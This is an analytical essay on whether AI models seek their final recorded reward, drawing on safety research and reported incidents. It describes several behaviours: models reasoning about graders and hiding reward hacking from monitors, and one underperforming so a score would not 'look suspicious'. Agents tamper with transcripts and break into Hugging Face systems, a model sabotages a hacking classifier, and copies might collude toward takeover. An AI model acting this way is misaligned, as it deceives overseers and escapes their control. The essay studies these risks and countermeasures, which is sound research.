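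Because of such worries, Shulman thought that revision would undermine myopia. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates what people hoped to get from myopia with an agent that gives no weight to the future and tries to imitate a person. This agent would never give someone an overly simple plan just to make their actions easier to imitate later. In the Hear This Idea interview, Michael Cohen describes a very myopic learner as one that chooses each action to maximise the next reward.

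An agent that wants only its next reward has no reason to plot if that reward arrives at once and never changes. But if people can change the reward a year later, the agent may care who controls the database then. The same problem affects what Redwood Research calls "return-on-the-action seekers", which want the reward for a single action instead of the whole episode. Redwood Research thinks they might be less likely to take over than ordinary reward seekers, but wanting the reward for only one action doesn't help if someone can still change that reward a year later.

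### Would the copies cooperate?

On-episode reward seekers would have to agree to take control of the record together, and keeping such a plan secret could be difficult. If 1,000 copies must stay silent and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting the plan, the probability that none does is only 37%, far below the 86% needed for an attempt to be worthwhile. But copies with the same weights don't make independent decisions. If one finds the plan attractive, others in a similar situation probably will too, and the same is true of reporting it. Cooperation might therefore be either very common or almost absent, and testing a few copies could give developers a reasonable idea of which, unless the copies recognised the test.

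Copies also don't all have to start with the same aim. Redwood Research suggests that an ambitious goal might arise in one copy by chance and then spread, for example through persistent memory or shared context. Shulman's threat would also make silence more attractive, because a copy that reports the plan leaves a transcript that the winners can read if the plan succeeds anyway.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

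*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent might seek control of its reward because it can't tell what the reward is meant to represent. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explains this with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent, which has to learn how its actions affect that number.

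The agent could interpret its reward as the number on the box or as the number that the camera sends. As long as the camera works properly, both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. They would predict different rewards if someone held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Similarly, when people send a large reward to indicate that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. According to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to interfere with how it gets its reward.

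*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes how an agent might investigate what determines its reward. In one of its models of the world, reward is the number entered at a certain keyboard, while in the other it is how satisfied the operators are. The agent could benefit from taking over the keyboard once to see what happens, then adjusting its strategy to the result.

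This argument assumes that the agent plans in an environment it is still learning about and thinks of both explanations. It also assumes that the benefits of testing them outweigh the drawbacks, and that the agent can interfere with its reward and overcome the people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, compares that contest to playing Go against AlphaGo, but notes that the argument doesn't apply to simple systems with a restricted set of actions. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

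Alex Turner's objection applies here too. He doubts that reinforcement learning usually produces agents that choose their actions to maximise reward, as the paper's agent does. The interview also covers whether models really "get" or want reward. If they don't, the ambiguity about the source of the reward may not matter much.

The agent also receives its reward as an observation, whereas a language model may only write text and never see the score. Such a model couldn't take over the keyboard, watch its reward and learn from the result, so it would have to work out from its knowledge of training that the score exists. Initial assumptions also matter, because an agent that starts out strongly convinced that reward means people's satisfaction could remain convinced if its observations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

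Revising rewards lowers the final score for an experiment that people discover, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity about what reward is. An agent that takes over the keyboard might get a score of 1 for a week before people discover what it did and change the score to −2. It could conclude that reward depends on people's satisfaction, or that reward is the last number anyone enters and it should have kept people away from the keyboard for longer. The result fits both explanations, whose predictions differ only for interference that nobody ever corrects.

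### Would a model care about a record it will never see?

The copy that repaired the program has usually stopped running by the time an engineer changes its score. In ordinary language-model training, the copy may not see its delivered reward either, because grading comes after its last token. So if it is strange for a model to care about a number it may never see, that is an objection to reward-seeking in general, not just to seeking the final recorded reward.

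The objection is stronger for scores that change after the last update, because a model that wants its current actions reinforced has no use for a high number that never enters training. It would need to control the training system as well as the database, while a model that wants the stored number itself would need only the database. A model that uses reward to advance a long-term goal could stop caring about reinforcement or the stored number once it had enough power to pursue the goal directly, but it would be no less likely to attempt a takeover.

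A deployed model's actions may never be scored. OpenAI counts a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader, so a reward seeker might behave well for the monitor even if nobody uses the monitor's judgments for training. A final-reward seeker might also suspect that the company will score old conversations later and use them to train the next model. But if it becomes convinced that no one will ever score its actions, its desire for a high score gives it no reason to choose one action over another. Redwood Research warns that a model in this position might start to reflect on what it wants, with unpredictable results.

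## What do experiments and incidents show?

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a model aims at its final recorded reward. The nearest evidence supports the weaker claims that some models have information about their graders and that some change their behavior to suit them. A model that does both could still be aiming only at the reward delivered at the time.

### What would a direct test look like?

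Researchers could build an experiment from the repair task by training a model on thousands of repairs, with unit tests giving the first score. An auditor would later read some of the code and change the scores, and the training system would apply exact corrections. Every prompt would state truthfully when an auditor will read the code, if ever, and when the score locks. After training, the researchers would vary those two dates and count how often the model cheats.

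| Information in the prompt | Model that wants the delivered reward | Model that wants the final recorded reward | Model that wants people's lasting good opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will read the code | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| An auditor reads it on Friday, and the score locks in a month | Cheats | Repairs | Repairs |
| An auditor reads it on Friday, but the score locks tonight | Cheats | Cheats | Repairs |

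The most informative case is an audit that comes after the score has locked. If the model cheats there but repairs the program when the auditor can still change the score, its behaviour depends on whether the score can be revised. Comparing a model that expects an audit with one that expects none isn't enough to show this, because a model might behave well under audit for several reasons.

The researchers could add tasks in which the auditor can change the score but the company promises not to train on the change. A model that aims for a high final score in the database would still repair the program, while a model that aims to have its current actions reinforced would cheat if it believed the promise.

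The model might also memorise which phrases in the prompt go with which behaviour. To check for this, researchers could train it on revision windows of a day or a week, then test it on year-long windows described in new words. They would also need to audit some kinds of training task often and others rarely, so that neither always cheating nor never cheating earns the most reward.

A cheaper version could let the model grade itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a setup in which a model writes a response, gives it a grade between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A grade of 1 always earns more than an honest lower grade, and the models' grades did become inflated. Suppose an auditor catches an inflated grade with probability $p$ and replaces it with the response's true quality $r$. Inflating then earns

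$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\,r = r + (1-p)(1-r),$$

which is still more than the honest $r$ unless the auditor catches every case. So correcting the grade would not be enough to make honesty pay. The auditor would have to put the score below $r$ as a penalty. With such a penalty in place, researchers could compare how much the model inflates its grades when they lock immediately and when they stay open.

### Do models know about their graders?

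OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, follows a model's written reasoning through part of o3's training, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario, such as guessing how someone will score the answer. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the scoring or doesn't decide whether it is in training or in a test.

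Although this training included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment-test transcripts in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In tests of engineering ability, the share in which it thought its alignment was being tested stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in at least one task metagaming became more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

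Some of the published excerpts involve checks that come after the model has acted. In one task, the model fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets later, then must give a copy of its answers to a safety board. It reasons that it can lie because the board apparently can't check the copy, but then considers that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers and penalise any changes. In an impossible coding task, it wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits.

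In another excerpt from the survey task, "maximize final reward" probably just means getting a high score at the end, since the model then writes that it cares only about the "grade for this conversation". None of these excerpts describes a score that changes after it is given. A model could worry about a hidden test that comes before its first score without caring whether that score is later revised.

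*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical post on LessWrong, questions OpenAI's interpretation of the transcripts, referring to them as cases in which metagaming has "supposedly occurred". It also quotes OpenAI's statements that metagaming does no harm in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very low during this part of training.

Some other models rarely mention being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families on MASK, a test of honesty, with 3,000 outputs from each. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and at most 0.2% described adapting to the test. These figures cover only what the models wrote. Højmark and colleagues mention that Anthropic instead monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and detected awareness of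 a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled.

It is hard to tell whether safety training removes this kind of reasoning. Between the end of the capability training that OpenAI studied and o3's release, metagaming in the impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a task that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have acquired better reasons for behaving well, or it may still reason in the old way without writing it down. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

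In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 got lower scores than two other training snapshots. A commenter suggested that safety training might undo a drive towards reward or only mask it. More capability training might then bring it back.

### Do models act on what they know?

Højmark and colleagues tested this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated articles, textbooks and papers that presented invented facts as true, then trained two copies of the same model on documents with opposite claims. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse.

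Their measure is the difference between the two copies' behaviour:

$$\text{grader gap} = r(\text{grader prefers } f) - r(\text{grader prefers the opposite}),$$

where $r$ is how often a copy's output has feature $f$. The other authority always prefers whatever the grader doesn't, so a model has to choose between them. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the other authority. Researchers could also write the grader's preference into the prompt, but models might not believe it or might recognise the test. In one such case, GPT-5.5 noticed the contrast between user and grader, treated it as a test, and submitted the code that the user wanted.

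The most striking result comes from a coding task in which the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish without that tool. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late snapshot of o3, with about 300 attempts for each belief:

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
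|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise in close to 87% of attempts before it read any of the documents, so the ones about a grader that rewards finishing changed little. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made the model keep its word. If its honesty depends that much on the grader, developers can't be sure that it would stay honest without one.

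To check that their measure works, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. In a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average gap on coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a Kimi K2.5 model that had not learned to hack as thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks the measure correctly identified which of the three each model favoured.

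This is good evidence that beliefs about a grader can change what a model does, but the documents didn't differ on when a score becomes final. The same method could test whether a model aims at the final recorded reward. One copy of the model would read documents describing auditors who revise scores for a year, and the other would read that scores lock on delivery. If only the second copy cheated on tasks that auditors read later, the difference would come from its belief about whether scores can be revised.

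One reported case looks more like concern about a later check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes how the model behaves in tests. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers but submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A final-reward seeker might likewise accept a lower score now to reduce the risk of discovery.

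A model that wanted people's good opinion, or wanted to avoid being shut down, could have done the same. So could a delivered-reward seeker that expected someone to check before recording the score. The case shows that a model can consider the risk of being discovered and give up some of its score because of it, but we can't tell from one transcript which motive it had.

### What does training on penalties teach?

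Cotra suspected that penalties would teach a model to avoid only the misbehaviour people can find. A 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, summarised in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), supports part of this. They found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only its actions, but that training a model to satisfy the monitor taught it to hide its intentions.

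That is close to Cotra's prediction, since the training pressure changed what people could see without removing the intention behind it. But the result doesn't show which reward the model aims at, because a model that aims only at the reward delivered at the time has just as much reason to hide its intentions from a monitor whose verdict counts towards that reward.

Khursheed and colleagues' experiments show that a model can easily learn to misbehave in one context and behave well in another. They first taught gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained the model with rewards that contradicted the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests in a particular style and penalised it for answering the same kind of request in plain language.

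For comparison, they gave the same training to the original gpt-oss-20b, which had never been trained on the constitution. Its rate of harmful answers to requests in the rewarded style rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps, while its answers to plain requests barely changed. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% after the same number of steps and had almost caught up by step 120.

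A selective hacker would have to learn a similar rule, based on the chance of discovery instead of the style. Khursheed and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that training can produce such a policy, even after earlier training in good behaviour. But the style was visible in every request and always determined the reward, whereas an engineer's audits would be much harder to predict. A model could also produce this result without thinking about reward, just by learning to respond differently to the two styles.

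In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They tested the models on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and mixing in rewards for following the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

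Monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. In the experiment with harmful requests, 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers followed an argument that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues had not penalised either kind of model for being caught hacking. So hard-to-detect hacks could come from a model that has learned both a rule and a habit of breaking it, rather than from an attempt to protect a score against later discovery.

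Reward hacking might also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse on unrelated prompts. The study used environments from Anthropic's production training.

Attention to graders alone doesn't produce the effect. OpenAI tested o3 snapshots from the part of training in which metagaming increased, using some of the tests from Anthropic's 2025 study, and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. The snapshots had rarely succeeded at reward hacking, which might explain why the results differed from Anthropic's. In any case, a model that hacks more widely after such training could be aiming at its score as it stands at any point in time, or not aiming at a score at all.

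### Giving up reward now for reward later

A final-reward seeker sometimes has to accept a lower score now to get a higher one later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when very simple learners make this kind of trade. In one experiment, each day's agent can help the next day's. In another, a program has to guess two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict.

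Guessing just above 0.5 raises the average squared error on the second number from 1 to about 1.25. It then lowers the average squared error at the next step by $\sigma^2$, the usual variance of the first number. So the program does better in the long run with the worse guess whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

Ordinary training didn't teach programs to make this trade, because each update responded only to the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, many programs learned to guess high. Those that happened to do so had lower errors by the time they were compared, so the selection step copied them.

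Both cases used the same measure of performance. The only change was an extra round of selection, which favoured programs based on the later results of their guesses. A company could create a similar pressure by keeping the model snapshot with the best corrected record.

It is unclear how much this would matter for a language model, since Krueger and colleagues' programs had only a couple of numbers to adjust and nothing in them represented a later reward. The results show that training can make a model give up reward now without making it aim for anything later.

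In a more recent example, a model appeared to protect rewards outside its own episode. The LessWrong post on the scope of reward-seeking cites a transcript in which the model had to write instructions for a classifier that would detect reward hacking and other worrying reasoning. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly, and wrote faulty instructions. Nobody was going to use the classifier on that episode, so weakening it couldn't improve the episode's first score.

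The post offers this as weak evidence that models can care about reward beyond the current episode. Researchers had built the model specifically to show reward hacking, so the behaviour didn't arise by itself, although they used environments from real training. The transcript also fits a different explanation. A model that cared only about its own final score might weaken the classifier in case somebody later ran it on old transcripts, including this one. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell the model that its transcript will be deleted before anyone uses the classifier. A model protecting only its own score would then have no reason to sabotage the classifier.

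### GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of rescoring

The clearest recent case of scores that change after review comes from an evaluation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated in its standard setup. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

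The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated task length for a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |

METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, which reduced the estimate by a factor of at least 24. It didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. For instance, leaving out the attempts with detected cheating gave a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, because few long tasks remained.

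If Sol had been aiming at its score after review, and had predicted the review well, it would presumably have avoided most of the cheating that METR found. The high rate of cheating therefore looks more like the result of seeking the reward delivered at the time, or of a habit of exploiting bugs. But Sol may have misjudged how closely METR would look. METR could also count only the cheating it detected, so a model skilled at seeking the final reward would have appeared to cheat rarely.

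METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Sol had already reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

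### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents were trying to do. The investigators, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

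Each agent was supposed to attack a practice target through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be beaten in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents ended up on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked, not for the answers.

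Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have had perfect scores by submitting those flags. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way, so many held back. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. The incident was an accidental version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment, in which only the belief about the grader changes.

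Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen a flag, because the scorer might find it earlier in their transcript. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample clearly wanted to tamper with their transcripts, or about 50% under looser criteria. Some agents tried to delete old log entries, though they recognised that a scorer probably wouldn't use these local logs. About 7% made their transcript show a different action from the one they had taken, but METR found only small, obvious tests of this.

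We can't tell from this incident whether the agents were seeking the final recorded reward or the reward delivered at the time. They acted very much like final-reward seekers when they worried about an old record, tried to change it and took large risks to learn how someone would read it. But the check they feared would have come before their first score, so a delivered-reward seeker with the same false belief would have had the same reason to tamper.

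Some agents also ran experiments that could break their own task so that other agents could learn from the result. This might suggest concern for other copies' rewards, but many of the volunteers had little to lose. One recruiter told an agent that its score wouldn't suffer because it was already poisoned. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they helped even if they had no concern for reward.

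The agents' reasoning about tampering hints at who they expected to read their transcripts. In every case METR saw, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They also discussed cheating openly in their written reasoning and showed no interest in disguising it. METR suggests they may have learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries not to train on such reasoning. An agent that cared about its score after a human investigation should have worried, since that reasoning was among the first things the investigators read.

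METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and the model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents too charitably, so subtler tampering could have escaped notice. The agents METR could observe were concerned with the next reader of their transcripts and apparently gave little thought to later readers.

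## What can developers do?

If a company never corrected its scores, models would have no corrections to anticipate, but any model that fooled the first grader would keep its reward. Developers therefore have to decide how long a score can be changed, who can change it, and how the change can be used in training.

### Closing the record early

A company could make every score final one day after the episode. A model that believed this would gain nothing from controlling the score database next year, so it would have little reason to wait for a chance to seize it. Its tricks would also be easier to find, because it might not hide them from an engineer who read its code a week later. Redwood Research expects many models that seek reward, or something close to it, to be too short-sighted to care whether anyone catches them eventually, "at least until developers retroactively train them to care".

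But those tricks would keep their reward. Suppose the engineer would find 10% of tricks within a day and 60% within a month. If the record closes after a day, a trick earns $1 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ on average, and training favours it over an honest repair that earns 0.5. If the record closes after a month, a trick earns −0.8 on average and training favours honesty, but the model has a reason to think a month ahead. For training to favour honesty with a short window, the company has to find more than one in six tricks before the record closes, which means paying more people to read code sooner. The company can still use tricks it finds later to improve the tests for future tasks.

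The model also has to believe that the developer will keep to the deadline. Redwood Research suggests that developers reserve a trusted section of the prompt and always describe rewards honestly there. It doubts that lying would work, because future models will probably keep learning during deployment and find out. Similarly, if a company reopened a closed score after one serious incident, models would have reason to doubt every deadline it announced afterwards.

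Making recorded rewards final quickly may matter even more for a model that monitors another model. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research argues that a reward seeker would probably report a misbehaving copy of itself, since covering for the copy brings no reward and might lose it some. But the copy could promise to reward the monitor after a takeover. If the monitor cares about its recorded score and that score becomes final the same evening, the promise gives it no reason to cover for the copy. If the score can still be changed years later, the AIs that took over could raise it as promised.

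### Repairing the task and retraining

When a company discovers a trick too late to correct the score, it can instead repair the tests, load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the trick first earned reward, and train again from there. No update penalises an old episode, so the new run doesn't train the model to take later reviews into account.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint also removes the effect of the original reward, because that checkpoint was saved before the reward updated the model. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra worries about what happens if Alex, a hypothetical AI model, exploits a security hole to raise its score, even as an experiment. The update would immediately strengthen whatever inclination led Alex to try, and a later penalty might not be enough to reverse it.

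Retraining from an earlier checkpoint can take a lot of computing power. If the trick first succeeds at step 300 of a 1,000-step run and the engineer finds it at step 900, the company has to repeat 600 steps. It also has to know when the trick began, because a model restored from step 400 would already have partly learned the trick.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use "patching" to mean the wider practice of noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. Patching works only if people can detect the problem, design a fix that doesn't break the model, and switch off and replace the old model, all before serious damage occurs. They considered it reasonable for the systems of 2025 but expected it to fail as models became more capable. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that damage can occur before a patch is in place.

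Repeated retraining also selects for models that pass the audit, including those that cheat undetected. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of producing an honest model, a 40% chance of producing one whose cheating the audit finds, and a 10% chance of producing one whose cheating it misses. A company that retrains until the audit finds nothing has a one in six chance of ending up with a model that cheats, compared with one in ten for an undetected cheat from a single run. *AI mistake seeding* raises a related concern that an outer loop around training could favour models that give up reward in one pass to gain more in a later one.

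Redwood Research expects that this selection may leave "influence-seekers" as well as more patient reward seekers. Influence-seekers want to keep shaping the AI's behaviour, even if that means getting less reward. Loading an old checkpoint erases what such a model wants to preserve, so it has a strong reason to avoid discovery. It couldn't have learned about rollbacks from an earlier one, because the company discarded the weights that went through it. But it might have read about the practice or worked out that a company would do this.

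### Better-informed evaluators

Cotra also considers having better-informed people grade how a model treats less-informed ones. Alex might answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round grade its honesty. She also gives a deliberately simple example of a longer sequence, in which Alex talks to third-graders while sixth-graders judge it, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge it, and so on. The hope is that Alex will learn to expect a better judge every time and always be honest, as the safest choice.

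Cotra expects this to prevent some but not all deception. Alex would know that its designers can't keep finding better evaluators forever. It could behave as if the best evaluators they could plausibly employ were always watching, and still deceive those evaluators wherever they are predictably wrong. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, with the brightest scholars of the age as graders. Alex would still get more reward for telling them what they believed about the solar system than for telling them the truth.

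Revising scores creates a similar ladder if later reviewers know more than earlier ones. The best reviewer affects the model's choice only if she reads enough episodes. Suppose she catches nine in ten of the tricks in the episodes she reads, but the company can show her only one episode in ten. The chance of discovery is then 9%, so a trick earns 0.73 on average, still more than an honest repair. She would have to read about 19% of episodes for honest repairs to earn more, and even that wouldn't be enough if the model could tell which ones she would read.

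Developers can also help evaluators judge Alex's actions more accurately. They could ask Alex to justify its actions, which Cotra expects to work well in mathematics but less well in policy or economics, where the most persuasive argument may be wrong. They could also use debate, which breaks a difficult claim into smaller ones until people can judge each of them. The only systematic study of debate Cotra knew of in 2022 used people instead of models, and found that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy. She thought other ideas might help more, including training evaluators to resist manipulation and having them reward honest procedures instead of good results.

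Redwood Research suggests that developers might put off checking some work until they have superintelligent AI to help. A final-reward seeker would then have a reason to work carefully now, but also a reason to care who builds and controls the AI that later judges its work.

### How MONA limits planning

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, limits which consequences can reinforce an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early action for rewards that come later. At step $i$, it favours the action with the highest expected value of

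$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count less. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement:

$$r_i^I + r_i^A.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. After the first step, the overseer judges whether the tests look useful, and the training system uses only that judgement to train the model on test-writing. The model then writes the program and gets a separate reward for it. Very easy tests would raise the second reward, but that gain doesn't count towards the first step, so training doesn't encourage the model to write easy tests.

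Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried almost exactly this. They asked a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to write ten tests and then a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's score depended mainly on the share of the tests it passed. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but did badly on better, held-back tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they believed affected its learning in subtle ways.

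In a second experiment, the model reviewed made-up loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the rewritten text. The applications were designed so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In five runs, ordinary training produced more accurate decisions than were possible without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. In one example, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

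The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every other step. The camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. But an agent that blocked the camera could push in both, and the reward for the second box could offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time didn't learn to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find one that avoided the hack.

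MONA would not prevent the trick in the repair example, because a model can write the expected outputs into its code in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a hack that MONA doesn't address, but they argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, provided developers keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

MONA can also reduce performance, because the model doesn't learn plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible to learn a move like Move 37 with MONA. AlphaGo played that move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it baffled top players at first. They prove that MONA loses no performance if the approval comes from perfect foresight, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects what the expert would go on to achieve. They don't give a general estimate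 of the loss with real overseers, and they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

### Approval that uses hindsight

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action without seeing its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by replacing the overseer with a frozen model. The frozen model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and they used the result as approval for the rewriting. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Optimising one step at a time didn't prevent this, because the approval now depended on the consequences.

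Revising an approval score can have the same effect. Suppose an overseer gives a model's tests a score of 0.6 today, then raises it to 0.9 next month because the finished program sold well. Training on 0.9 would reward the model for what happened after it wrote the tests, including anything it did to influence sales. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward, but not later ones. That guarantee fails if later events can change the current reward. Developers could still correct a typing mistake or a misread test, as long as the new score used only information available when the model acted.

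MONA conflicts with using hindsight to improve feedback, as when simulated shoppers rated chatbots after seeing what they had bought. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can address this kind of single-step hack, but argue that it can encourage multi-step ones. For future superhuman models, they would combine foresight with other ways to catch single-step hacks. Developers who revise scores after seeing the results would have to give up part of MONA's protection.

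### Planning with the current reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that plan by predicting the outcomes of their actions. In the basic design, the agent scores every predicted outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. An agent currently rewarded for diamonds would gain nothing by rewriting its function to reward rocks, because it would score the resulting pile of rocks with its current function.

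This removes the reason to tamper with the function but can create a reason to resist correction. An agent rewarded for rocks may try to keep its function unchanged if it foresees that the user will switch the reward to diamonds. In a second design, the agent plans as if it will always have its current function, so it has no reason to prevent the user's correction or to bring it about.

Everitt and Hutter call a system weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible system also has an incentive to preserve the user's ability to make updates, for example by repairing a broken communication channel. It avoids hard-to-reverse changes that the user might later object to.

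In the repair task, an agent of the second design would look for the code that scores best on the current tests. Its goal wouldn't include the stored number, so it would have no reason to interfere with the database or the engineer's access. But it would still write the expected outputs into the code, because the current tests reward that. If the engineer replaced the tests, the agent would aim at the new ones from then on.

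Everitt and Hutter treat tampering with the feedback that trains a reward function as a separate problem. Hiding a log from a reviewer is closer to tampering with feedback than to rewriting the function. One possible solution is to use the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a harmless default policy. A company could then judge the code by the standards its reviewers would have adopted if the model had not tried to persuade them, though it would have to estimate those standards.

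These designs are hard to apply to current language models because group relative policy optimisation adjusts a policy without giving it an explicit reward function for judging its plans. If the company trains on revised scores, the policy can still learn to anticipate them. Restricting access to the stored scores would make tampering harder, though Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents become more capable.

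Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers deliberately teach a model to value scoring well on its current task, with the score defined as a function of its output and not as "a specific number stored somewhere". The model would then gain nothing by editing a database where its score is stored. In deployment, developers could satisfy the model by telling it that it had scored well. The model would still have a reason to hack its reward in training, and someone who convincingly posed as a developer might also be able to satisfy it.

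### Criteria that a model can't influence

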